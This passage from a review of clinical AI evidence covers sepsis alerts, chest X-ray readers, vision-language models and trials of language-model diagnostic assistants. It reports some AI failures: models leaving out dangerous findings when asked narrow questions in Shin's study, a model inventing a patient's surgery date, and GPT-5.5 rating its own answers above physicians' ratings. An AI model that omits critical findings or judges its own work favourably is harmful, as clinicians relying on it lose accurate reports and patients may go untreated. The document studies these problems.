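The reduction in deaths appears only after statistical adjustment. Wards switched the alert on as the COVID-19 pandemic progressed, and 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. A fair comparison has to adjust for this difference, so the result depends on how well the statistical model does so. The extra bowel infections are a plausible side effect of warnings that lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics.

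Nurses and doctors each acknowledged more than 70% of the visible alerts, so alert fatigue was less of a problem than with the Epic model. SCREEN did not compare its three-sign rule with a machine-learning model, and nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that the revised Epic model reduces deaths. Dutta and colleagues mention one favourable study of the original model, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the model was introduced. However, the study compared periods before and after the model's introduction and identified patients from billing codes. If the alert led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even without any lives being saved.

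### Performance after installation

A tool's output can also change when its patients change, even if nobody alters the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original Epic model's alerts around the start of the pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations.

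The researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong, and some increase was to be expected because the remaining patients were sicker. But hospitals had designed their sepsis responses mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert may have been of little use for a patient whose organs were failing because of a virus. Michigan Medicine paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

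Performance doesn't always drift. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in the revised model over almost six months in 2024, though that period was fairly stable.

Sepsis alerts are difficult to monitor because they can change the data researchers use to check them. A false warning may lead a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. Under Sepsis-3, the patient may then count as a sepsis case, and the warning as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after hospitals installed the new version. Hospitals can avoid the problem by running a model silently before they turn on its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did, but they can't repeat that check later without withdrawing the alert from some patients.

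### What decided the results

All these tools have the same narrow task, so scope can't explain why their results differ. The number of inputs doesn't explain it either, since the revised Epic model still uses much of the patient's record and is far more accurate than the original.

Timing had the largest measurable effect. At Michigan, with the same model and patients, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had acted. The definition of sepsis changed the AUROC by 0.09 in Massachusetts, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the four sites that tested the revised model.

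Local training probably helped too, but its share of the improvement is unknown because Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the training method together, and every site in the 2026 study had retrained the model. Even after retraining, the sites needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, and a hospital can find the right one only by testing the model on its own patients. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the revised model, and more than 100 were still using the original.

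## Medical image readers for one finding or for many

A sepsis alert uses much of a patient's record to answer one question, while a single chest X-ray may show many different problems, such as an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, a tumour, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. Some software looks for only one of these, but comprehensive readers check for many. Both can start from the same X-ray, which makes it easier to compare narrow tools with broad ones.

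### How developers build image readers

To build a reader for one finding, a developer collects scans, has radiologists mark the ones that show the abnormality, and trains a neural network to score new scans for it. A threshold then turns each score into a yes or a no. Most earlier software for three-dimensional scans was built this way, according to Ye and colleagues.

A comprehensive reader can work the same way, with one score for each finding on a closed list, but the labelling takes far more effort. Annalise.ai trained its chest X-ray reader on 821,681 images from 284,649 patients. *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (Jones, Danaher and colleagues, 2021) reports that three radiologists from a pool of 120 independently labelled each image. The finished model covered 124 findings.

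Few readers are this broad. *Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays*, a systematic review, found that models covered 16 findings on average, and that the next two broadest covered 72 and 54. The most common number was 14, because many developers trained on the same public collection of X-rays, labeled for 14 diseases. The scope of these readers seems to depend as much on the available data as on what doctors need.

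Foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks, avoid much of this labelling. In radiology they are often vision-language models, which combine image processing with a language model. Developers train them on scans paired with radiologists' reports. Such a model can draft a report or answer a question about a scan, and it is not limited to a fixed list of findings.

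### How researchers test them

Two figures describe most of how a single-finding reader performs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in routine use. Radiologists diagnosed an embolism in 84.1% of the scans the tool flagged and agreed with 97.2% of its negative results. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the tool's results may have influenced the radiologists.

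Testing an image reader for many findings requires confirmed cases of each one. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* tested CheXNeXt, which reads for 14 findings, on 420 X-rays that included at least 50 cases of each. Three chest specialists decided by majority vote what each X-ray showed. Fifty cases are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about eight percentage points, but narrowing that margin to five points requires 139.

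Broad readers have one advantage in testing, because a single X-ray can supply cases of several findings. CheXNeXt's test used 420 X-rays in total, whereas 14 separate test sets of 50 cases would have required 700 X-rays with an abnormality. The Annalise.ai reader reported an average of 5.1 findings per X-ray in routine use. At that rate, 139 cases of each of its 124 findings could in principle fit into about 3,400 X-rays. In practice, common findings would appear hundreds of times and rare ones hardly at all, so researchers have to add rare cases deliberately.

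Researchers also need to know whether image-reading software helps radiologists. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software, leaving enough time between sessions to forget the scans.

### Results for comprehensive chest X-ray readers

Doctors miss findings in about 30% of abnormal chest X-rays, according to earlier research cited in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024). An AI reader that looks for many kinds of findings might catch some of the missed ones.

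The largest test of this idea was a reader study of the Annalise.ai model. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model*, had 20 radiologists interpret 2,568 X-rays with and without the model, three months apart. The average AUROC across 127 findings was 0.713 for radiologists alone, 0.808 for radiologists with the model and 0.957 for the model alone. With the model, radiologists improved on 102 findings and were not meaningfully worse on another 19. The results for the other six were inconclusive.

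Despite its breadth, this model was significantly more accurate than unaided radiologists on 117 of 124 findings and comparable on the rest. But Annalise.ai paid for the study and employed most of the researchers, and the X-rays contained more abnormalities than radiologists would see in normal practice. Radiologists using the model scored 0.808, compared with 0.957 for the model alone, which suggests that they often overruled it when it was right. Part of the gap may also exist because radiologists saw minor findings but didn't record them.

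Jones and colleagues then studied the same model in ordinary practice. Eleven Australian radiologists used it on 2,972 consecutive cases over six weeks and saw its findings only after reading each X-ray themselves.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist agreed with the model completely | 2,569 | 86.5% |
| Radiologist rejected at least one finding | 390 | 13% |
| Model missed something the radiologist saw | 13 | 0.5% |
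| Radiologist changed the report significantly | 92 | 3.1% |
| Patient's care changed | 43 | 1.4% |

False alarms did not accumulate here, as they can over a long list of findings. With 124 findings and 95% specificity for each, a healthy patient would have had about six false alarms. The radiologists rejected nothing in 87% of cases, which corresponds to an average specificity of about 99.9% per finding if the errors were independent. The true figure may be lower, since hurried radiologists may have let trivial errors pass. They rejected a finding in about four cases for every report they improved, a much better ratio than hospitals get from most sepsis alerts.

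The study did not independently check which readings were correct, and the radiologists themselves decided which changes were significant. It therefore shows that they found the software tolerable and sometimes useful, but not how accurate it was.

### Rare findings

The Australian study also could not test rare findings, because a condition present in one X-ray in 1,000 would have appeared only about three times in the sample.

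*CARE-X* (2026) tested a vision-language model on five conditions that matter in intensive care, using 1,047 X-rays from hospital patients. Each condition was present in 2.6% to 5.2% of the X-rays, or about 27 to 54 cases. With so few cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of 8 to 11 percentage points. The developers also chose the warning thresholds on the same X-rays they used to measure performance, which makes the results look better than they would on new patients. They used cross-validation to estimate how much better.

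Models that learn from reports have particular trouble with rare conditions, because these appear in few training examples and their signs are often subtle. CARE-X therefore includes a separate classifier for listed findings, alongside the part that writes text. This adds narrow outputs to a broad model where its training was weakest.

### Aidoc's designation and draft reports

In June 2026 the FDA granted a breakthrough device designation to First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting reports on chest X-rays. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the software is meant to cover more than 100 findings. The designation is meant to speed up access to promising devices, but it is not a clearance. Aidoc cannot yet market First Read for patient care in the United States, and Aidoc (2026) says the device is for investigational use only. Aidoc also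 says the FDA granted the designation for four life-threatening findings, so the decision is not evidence that the software is reliable on the others.

Other companies are at the same stage. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* describes a similar tool for chest X-rays, and Harrison.ai received the same designation for its report-drafting software in November 2026. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports that only 16% of devices with this designation have received marketing authorisation.

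The FDA has cleared some broad readers that mark or sort findings and leave the report to the radiologist. In January 2026, Imaging Technology News (2026) reported that the FDA had cleared Aidoc's software for body CT scans, which moves patients with any of several urgent conditions up the queue. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device* reports 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity across a wide range of abdominal findings, though an average can hide poor performance on one condition. In September, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks the location of suspected abnormalities. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes it as reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model.

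Draft reports appear to save time. In a small reader study, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) found that radiologists needed about 2.5 minutes for an abnormal X-ray with AI help and 5.5 minutes without it. Harrison.ai reports a 49% reduction in time from its own pilot study. It also found that, on average over 14 important findings, the software's draft included 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist missed, so a radiologist who relied on the draft would still have missed the other 37%.

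### Off-task findings

The most serious objection to narrow image readers is that they miss findings they were not built to detect. A program that detects only lung nodules cannot report a collapsed lung on the same scan, just as IDx-DR cannot report glaucoma. Because tests of the nodule program count only nodules, it could have perfect sensitivity and specificity and still give no warning about a patient in immediate danger.

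This matters less if a radiologist examines the whole scan anyway, but radiologists also miss findings they aren't looking for. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which researchers pasted a matchbook-sized gorilla into a chest scan and asked radiologists to search for lung nodules. Of these radiologists, 83% did not report the gorilla, though many had looked straight at it, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. Similarly, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists overlooked signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. A narrow tool may add to the problem if its result leads the radiologist to think mainly about nodules.

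### The inattentional gap

In June 2026 Shin tested whether AI models also leave out serious findings when a user asks about something else. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings to make 64 written radiology scenarios. One of the findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air compresses the lung and heart. Four models received each scenario with three different instructions:

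- The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings.
- The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- The exclusive instruction asked for the nodule only and told the model to mention nothing else.

Two language models then judged whether each response had mentioned the dangerous finding. The table gives the share of scenarios in which it had.

| Model | Open | Focused | Exclusive |
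|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The inattentional gap, the difference between the open and focused columns, ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. The result for the exclusive instruction is unsurprising, since the models did what they were told. The result for the focused instruction is more worrying because that instruction is an ordinary request that doesn't forbid anything. The models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of scenarios, so they would have scored well on a test of that task alone.

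Models seem less likely to mention other findings when their answers are short. In 24 of the scenarios, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. With a single question, the models gave their shortest answers and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding in 88% of scenarios, but the two OpenAI models still never did.

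Shin also ran a version with images, closer to the gorilla experiment. When the models had to count ribs on images with a yellow star added, GPT-4o never mentioned the star, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the four models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases. Two of the 12 base images were not X-rays and two others were duplicates, but removing them did not change the direction of the results.

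Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. On 24 scenarios, GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable response to the narrower instructions, although only nine pairs of responses were usable for the focused instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, even when the instructions forbade it. The differences between companies suggest that training affects this behaviour, but the study did not examine how the models were trained.

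Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the focused reports that GPT-4o mini had written on 24 scenarios, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to point out any critical finding a report had omitted. The reports had omitted all 24 dangerous findings, and the second model caught every one. On 24 similar scenarios without a dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts, none of which described a nonexistent emergency. One disputed the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and the other two concerned missing statements that something was absent or unchanged.

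Catching 24 out of 24 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%. False alerts could also become a burden in routine use. If 10 of every 1,000 reports omitted a critical finding, a second check with the same false-alert rate would raise about 124 false alerts to find those ten.

The study has several other limits. Shin is its only author and constructed all the scenarios. The main scenarios were written descriptions that already stated the dangerous finding, so a doctor reading the same text could have seen it, and the models did not have to detect anything in an image. Both judges were language models that were also being tested, though Shin checked some of their decisions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were already about two years old. In a pilot on real chest X-rays, a model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when counting ribs. However, the judges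 disagreed too often to measure the effect.

The study also tested general models given narrow instructions, not devices built for a single finding. A dedicated nodule detector would never report the pneumothorax, whatever its instructions. Shin's results show that a broad model can lose its main advantage when a user asks it a narrow question. A hospital that buys a broad reader to catch off-task findings therefore needs to check that staff use it with open instructions.

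### General and specialised image models

Researchers use the word "specialist" for two kinds of image model. *Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model trained for particular tasks, such as finding and outlining one type of tumour, which is close to a narrow tool. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model trained mainly on medical images and text. Such a model may answer questions about X-rays, tissue samples, skin photographs and eye scans, so it is specialised in medicine but still very broad.

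Zhong and colleagues compared 18 models on 12 public collections of medical images. They matched most medical models with general ones of the same design and similar size, so that medical training was the main difference. Without further training, the medical models did better on some collections, mainly those with the type of image they had trained on, but not consistently. The researchers then gave the general models a little extra training for each task. For diagnosis, they trained only a simple classifier on the model's output. The adapted general models often matched or beat the best unadapted medical models, and on unfamiliar types of image they often matched or beat adapted medical models too.

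A widely repeated figure appears to be stronger evidence against specialised models. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) report the median rate at which models answered without hallucinating, that is, without producing plausible but false content. The rate was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for specialised medical models. Alshahrani and Behzad suggest that training on a narrow field can make a model invent things.

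The figure comes from *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 models on medical reasoning and on finding information, not on reading images. The medical models, which included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, were older than general models such as o3-mini, so age may explain part of the difference. The medical models can also answer almost any medical question, so their results are weak evidence about a tool like IDx-DR, which can give a wrong result but can't produce a diagnosis outside its short list.

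*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing narrow readers with broad ones. Lotfinia's team asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. If the first patient had an enlarged heart and the second didn't, a model that relied on the image should have changed its answer. The researchers also included simple classifiers, one for each finding, that used only the image. The scores below are averages of sensitivity and specificity on questions that required the image, so guessing gives 50%.

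| System | Type | Score | Relied on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier per finding | Single-finding | 66.0% | Yes |
| Gemma-4-26B | General | 63.4% | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 61.0% | Yes |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Medical | 57.4% | Yes |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 50.0% | No |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | General | 48.9% | Not consistently |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, so it would have scored perfectly on a test where every finding was present. The single-finding classifiers did slightly better than the other systems, but they answered 1,400 of the 1,976 questions and had the benefit of training on labelled examples of each finding. Both medical models were much smaller than the general ones, which may explain why they did worse. None of the systems was good enough to rely on. On a separate set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems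 scored between 50% and 73%.

Training for particular tasks can also improve a broad model. Zhang and colleagues built a CT reader that learned from radiologists' reports and from scans with organs and tumours already outlined. On abdominal scans covering 54 diseases, its average AUROC was 0.90, against 0.85 for the best model trained on reports alone. It also beat task-specific models on several kinds of tumour. Zhang and colleagues tested their own system on stored scans, so its accuracy in daily hospital use is unknown.

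## Large language models as diagnostic assistants

Large language models are the strongest challenge to the argument for narrow tools. They are broader than DXplain because they have no fixed list of diseases, yet doctors already use them far more than they used older diagnostic programs. On difficult published cases, several models have outperformed doctors by a wide margin. The benefits have been much smaller when doctors and patients have used the models.

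### Open questions, varying answers and invention

IDx-DR takes four photographs and returns one of three messages. A language model accepts anything a doctor or patient types and replies in words, so nobody can list all its possible inputs or answers. A doctor can type ten facts about a patient in about 3.6 million different orders. A validation study tests only the wordings its researchers used.

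In a study by Oxford researchers, slight changes in the wording of a question sometimes changed chatbots' advice dramatically, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The same question can also produce different answers, because a model builds its reply piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but rewording the question can still change the answer.

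Average results can be stable even if individual answers vary. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran a medical system called Doctorina twice on simulated consultations, and it outperformed the physicians on every measure both times. That is reassuring for a hospital choosing a system, but less so for a patient, who gets only one answer.

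Language models invent details. In a Boston clinic, a model told a patient that an operation they had already had was still to come, and a supervising doctor corrected it. An invented date, drug dose or journal article is hard to spot because it reads as fluently as a correct one.

### Hard published cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested language models on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each model or doctor began with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to one diagnosis. In older tests, the program usually received all the findings at once.

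Another language model had the case file and provided findings only in reply to specific requests. If the file didn't contain a test result, it made up a plausible one, because a blank reply would have suggested that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis. A separate model graded the final answers, and its grades mostly agreed with those of physicians.

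Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the last checks the panel's work for errors.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
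| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO's panel helped partly by asking cheap questions before ordering expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic reaction, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

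The models' lead over the physicians is too large to be due to chance, but the conditions were unfavourable to the physicians. They were all generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They also couldn't use search engines, because the published answers were online. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set. Most of those cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it either.

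A more serious limitation is that every patient in the test had a disease notable enough to publish. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses disease in healthy people, and they do not know whether its advantage extends to everyday illness. Berner and colleagues' 1994 test of four broad programs had the same limitation.

Models have also done better than physicians on more ordinary cases. Nkansah and colleagues used 150 simulated primary care consultations in Polish, in which the doctor or system had to gather the information. The leading diagnosis from Doctorina, the system tested, was correct in 82% of cases, compared with 57% for eight physicians. Its recommended tests and treatments also scored higher.

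In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did worst at differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms) and better at final diagnosis and patient management. They may therefore be weakest before anyone knows what the problem is, which is when a broad system is supposed to be most useful.

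### Real patients before an appointment

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, points out that most comparisons of doctors and models rely on simulated cases, which can't establish safety in real care. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston took a step beyond simulated cases with AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text chat. AMIE uses Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training and follows instructions to move through set phases, from the patient's main complaint to possible diagnoses.

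*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who used AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat and could stop it. Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from the records of the 98 patients who had attended. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for 88 patients (90%), among the first three for 73 (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

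These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the patients' own doctors received its list before the appointment. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a doctor's judgement, which AMIE might have influenced. AMIE did slightly better on these patients than on those with a confirming test, though it did well on both groups.

Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage here because they could examine the patient and knew what their clinic could offer.

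The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems. Two patients got through this screening because their records gave a different reason for the visit than the one they wanted to discuss, and the researchers had to remove them during the chat. Even a broad system therefore needs someone to recognise the patients it isn't meant for.

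### Accuracy alone and accuracy in use

A model that diagnoses well on its own may add little when a doctor uses it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

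Another trial of GPT-4 had a better result. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes how 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. According to the review, the two trials differed in their tasks and scoring, so the contrast doesn't show that models are generally better at advising on management than on diagnosis.

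Members of the public benefited even less. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) describes a randomised study that the university led with the engineering consortium MLCommons and other institutions, and calls it the largest user study of its kind. The 1,298 participants read ten medical scenarios and, for each, had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as whether to seek urgent care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

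| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The models had the medical knowledge to name the conditions, so most of the accuracy was lost in the exchange between person and chatbot. A person who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the important one or overlook the right answer among several suggestions. AMIE is designed to address the first problem by leading the conversation and summarising the patient's account for them to correct. Much better models have since replaced those in the Oxford study, but better medical knowledge alone can't fix errors that arise mainly in the conversation.

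Doctors can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being told in advance that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate, but they relied on it even when it was wrong. On the questions eligible for the experiment, the model was right 86% of the time, so a doctor who always followed it would have been wrong about one time in seven.

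Doctors lose some of a model's accuracy when they ignore its good advice, and they make new errors when they accept its bad advice. Narrow tools have the same problem, but their users have fewer kinds of error to learn to recognize.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used both a narrow and a broad system. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with three years of medical training and a supervised internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added if-then reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to more than 90% within a year, and that other work on quality contributed to the rise. But the reminders covered only a small part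 of what clinical officers see, and serious gaps remained in history-taking and diagnosis.

Penda then built AI Consult, which used OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. In the first version, the clinical officer had to click a button for advice, and did so in about 60% of visits. The version Penda introduced in January 2025 checks the record automatically at set points, such as when the officer enters a diagnosis or prescription. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must open a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore the advice.

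AI Consult is thus a broad model that Penda confined to particular decision points and a fixed form of reply, but it still behaved unexpectedly. During testing, closing a red alert counted as a new event, which triggered another check and sometimes another red alert. Penda also had to relax the threshold for red alerts because the model raised too many about gaps in patients' histories.

Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better did not clearly differ, at 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it.

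*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients benefited. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a wrong prescription or missed diagnosis.

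| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ranges from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the raw result, probably because the two groups of officers saw patients at different clinics. For example, 23% of patients in the AI group attended the largest clinic, compared with 9% of those in the other group. The trial suggests that AI Consult prevents at most about 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients and may prevent none.

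Expert reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate if the officer had AI Consult. Part of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, since the tool also prompts officers to record more. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in antibiotic or malaria prescribing, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Several of these comparisons involved few patients, and Penda's standards were already fairly high.

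The reviewers rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered 72% of these decisions unjustified, so the officers seem to have ignored much useful advice.

The tool's breadth also made the trial harder to design. A trial of a sepsis alert can count deaths from sepsis, but Agweyu and colleagues note that no measure for a single disease can measure the value of a tool that advises on all of primary care. Deaths and hospital admissions are relevant to every disease, but they are so rare in these clinics that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect. This difficulty supports the claim that narrow tools are easier to validate.

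The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. GPT-4o was already an older model when the results appeared, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better, though any improvement would still depend on whether officers follow the tool's advice.

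### Medical tools against general models

Companies also sell language model tools designed for doctors. Two studies from June 2026 reached different conclusions about whether these tools are better than general models. Both tested OpenEvidence, which *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* abbreviates to OE.

Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin found that general models did better than specialized clinical ones. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports results on two standard sets of 500 questions each, MedQA (in the style of the US medical licensing examination) and HealthBench (which measures agreement with expert clinicians).

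| | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The study's peer reviewers objected that the answers to these public questions might have been in the general models' training data. The researchers then added 100 real questions from doctors, and 12 clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source. The general models again outperformed the two medical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

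*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the study, saying the researchers had not disclosed that they had earlier sought access to its system for an AI tool of their own and been refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate's maker criticised the small sample of questions, which outsiders could not fully check because the researchers had published only examples.

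*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* reached the opposite conclusion. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. For every 100 comparisons on accuracy, OpenEvidence won about 25 more than it lost, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as many as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost about 21 more than it won. Length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was usually the shorter of the two, and when its answer was longer, it won about as often as it lost.

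None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, and they analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. However, the company supplied the questions, collected the data and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and they preferred its answers more strongly than the others did, though both groups preferred them. OpenEvidence's margin on accuracy fell from 25 points to 10 when only "much better" ratings counted as wins.

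The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | NYU Langone study | *Expert Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the doctors' questions | An organisation's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of these questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12 clinicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Rating method | Each answer separately | Two answers side by side |
| Preferred | General models | OpenEvidence |

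In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to one type of tool, and that type performed better. Doctors probably choose a tool partly because it suits their question, so each set of questions may have favoured the type it came from. Testing both sets on the same systems, with the same raters, would show how much this matters.

AI models are also doubtful substitutes for physicians as judges of answers. The NYU Langone researchers used a panel of three models to mark answers to the standard questions. In *Expert Evaluation*, models that judged the same pairs of answers as the physicians generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 also rated its own answers much more favourably than the physicians did.

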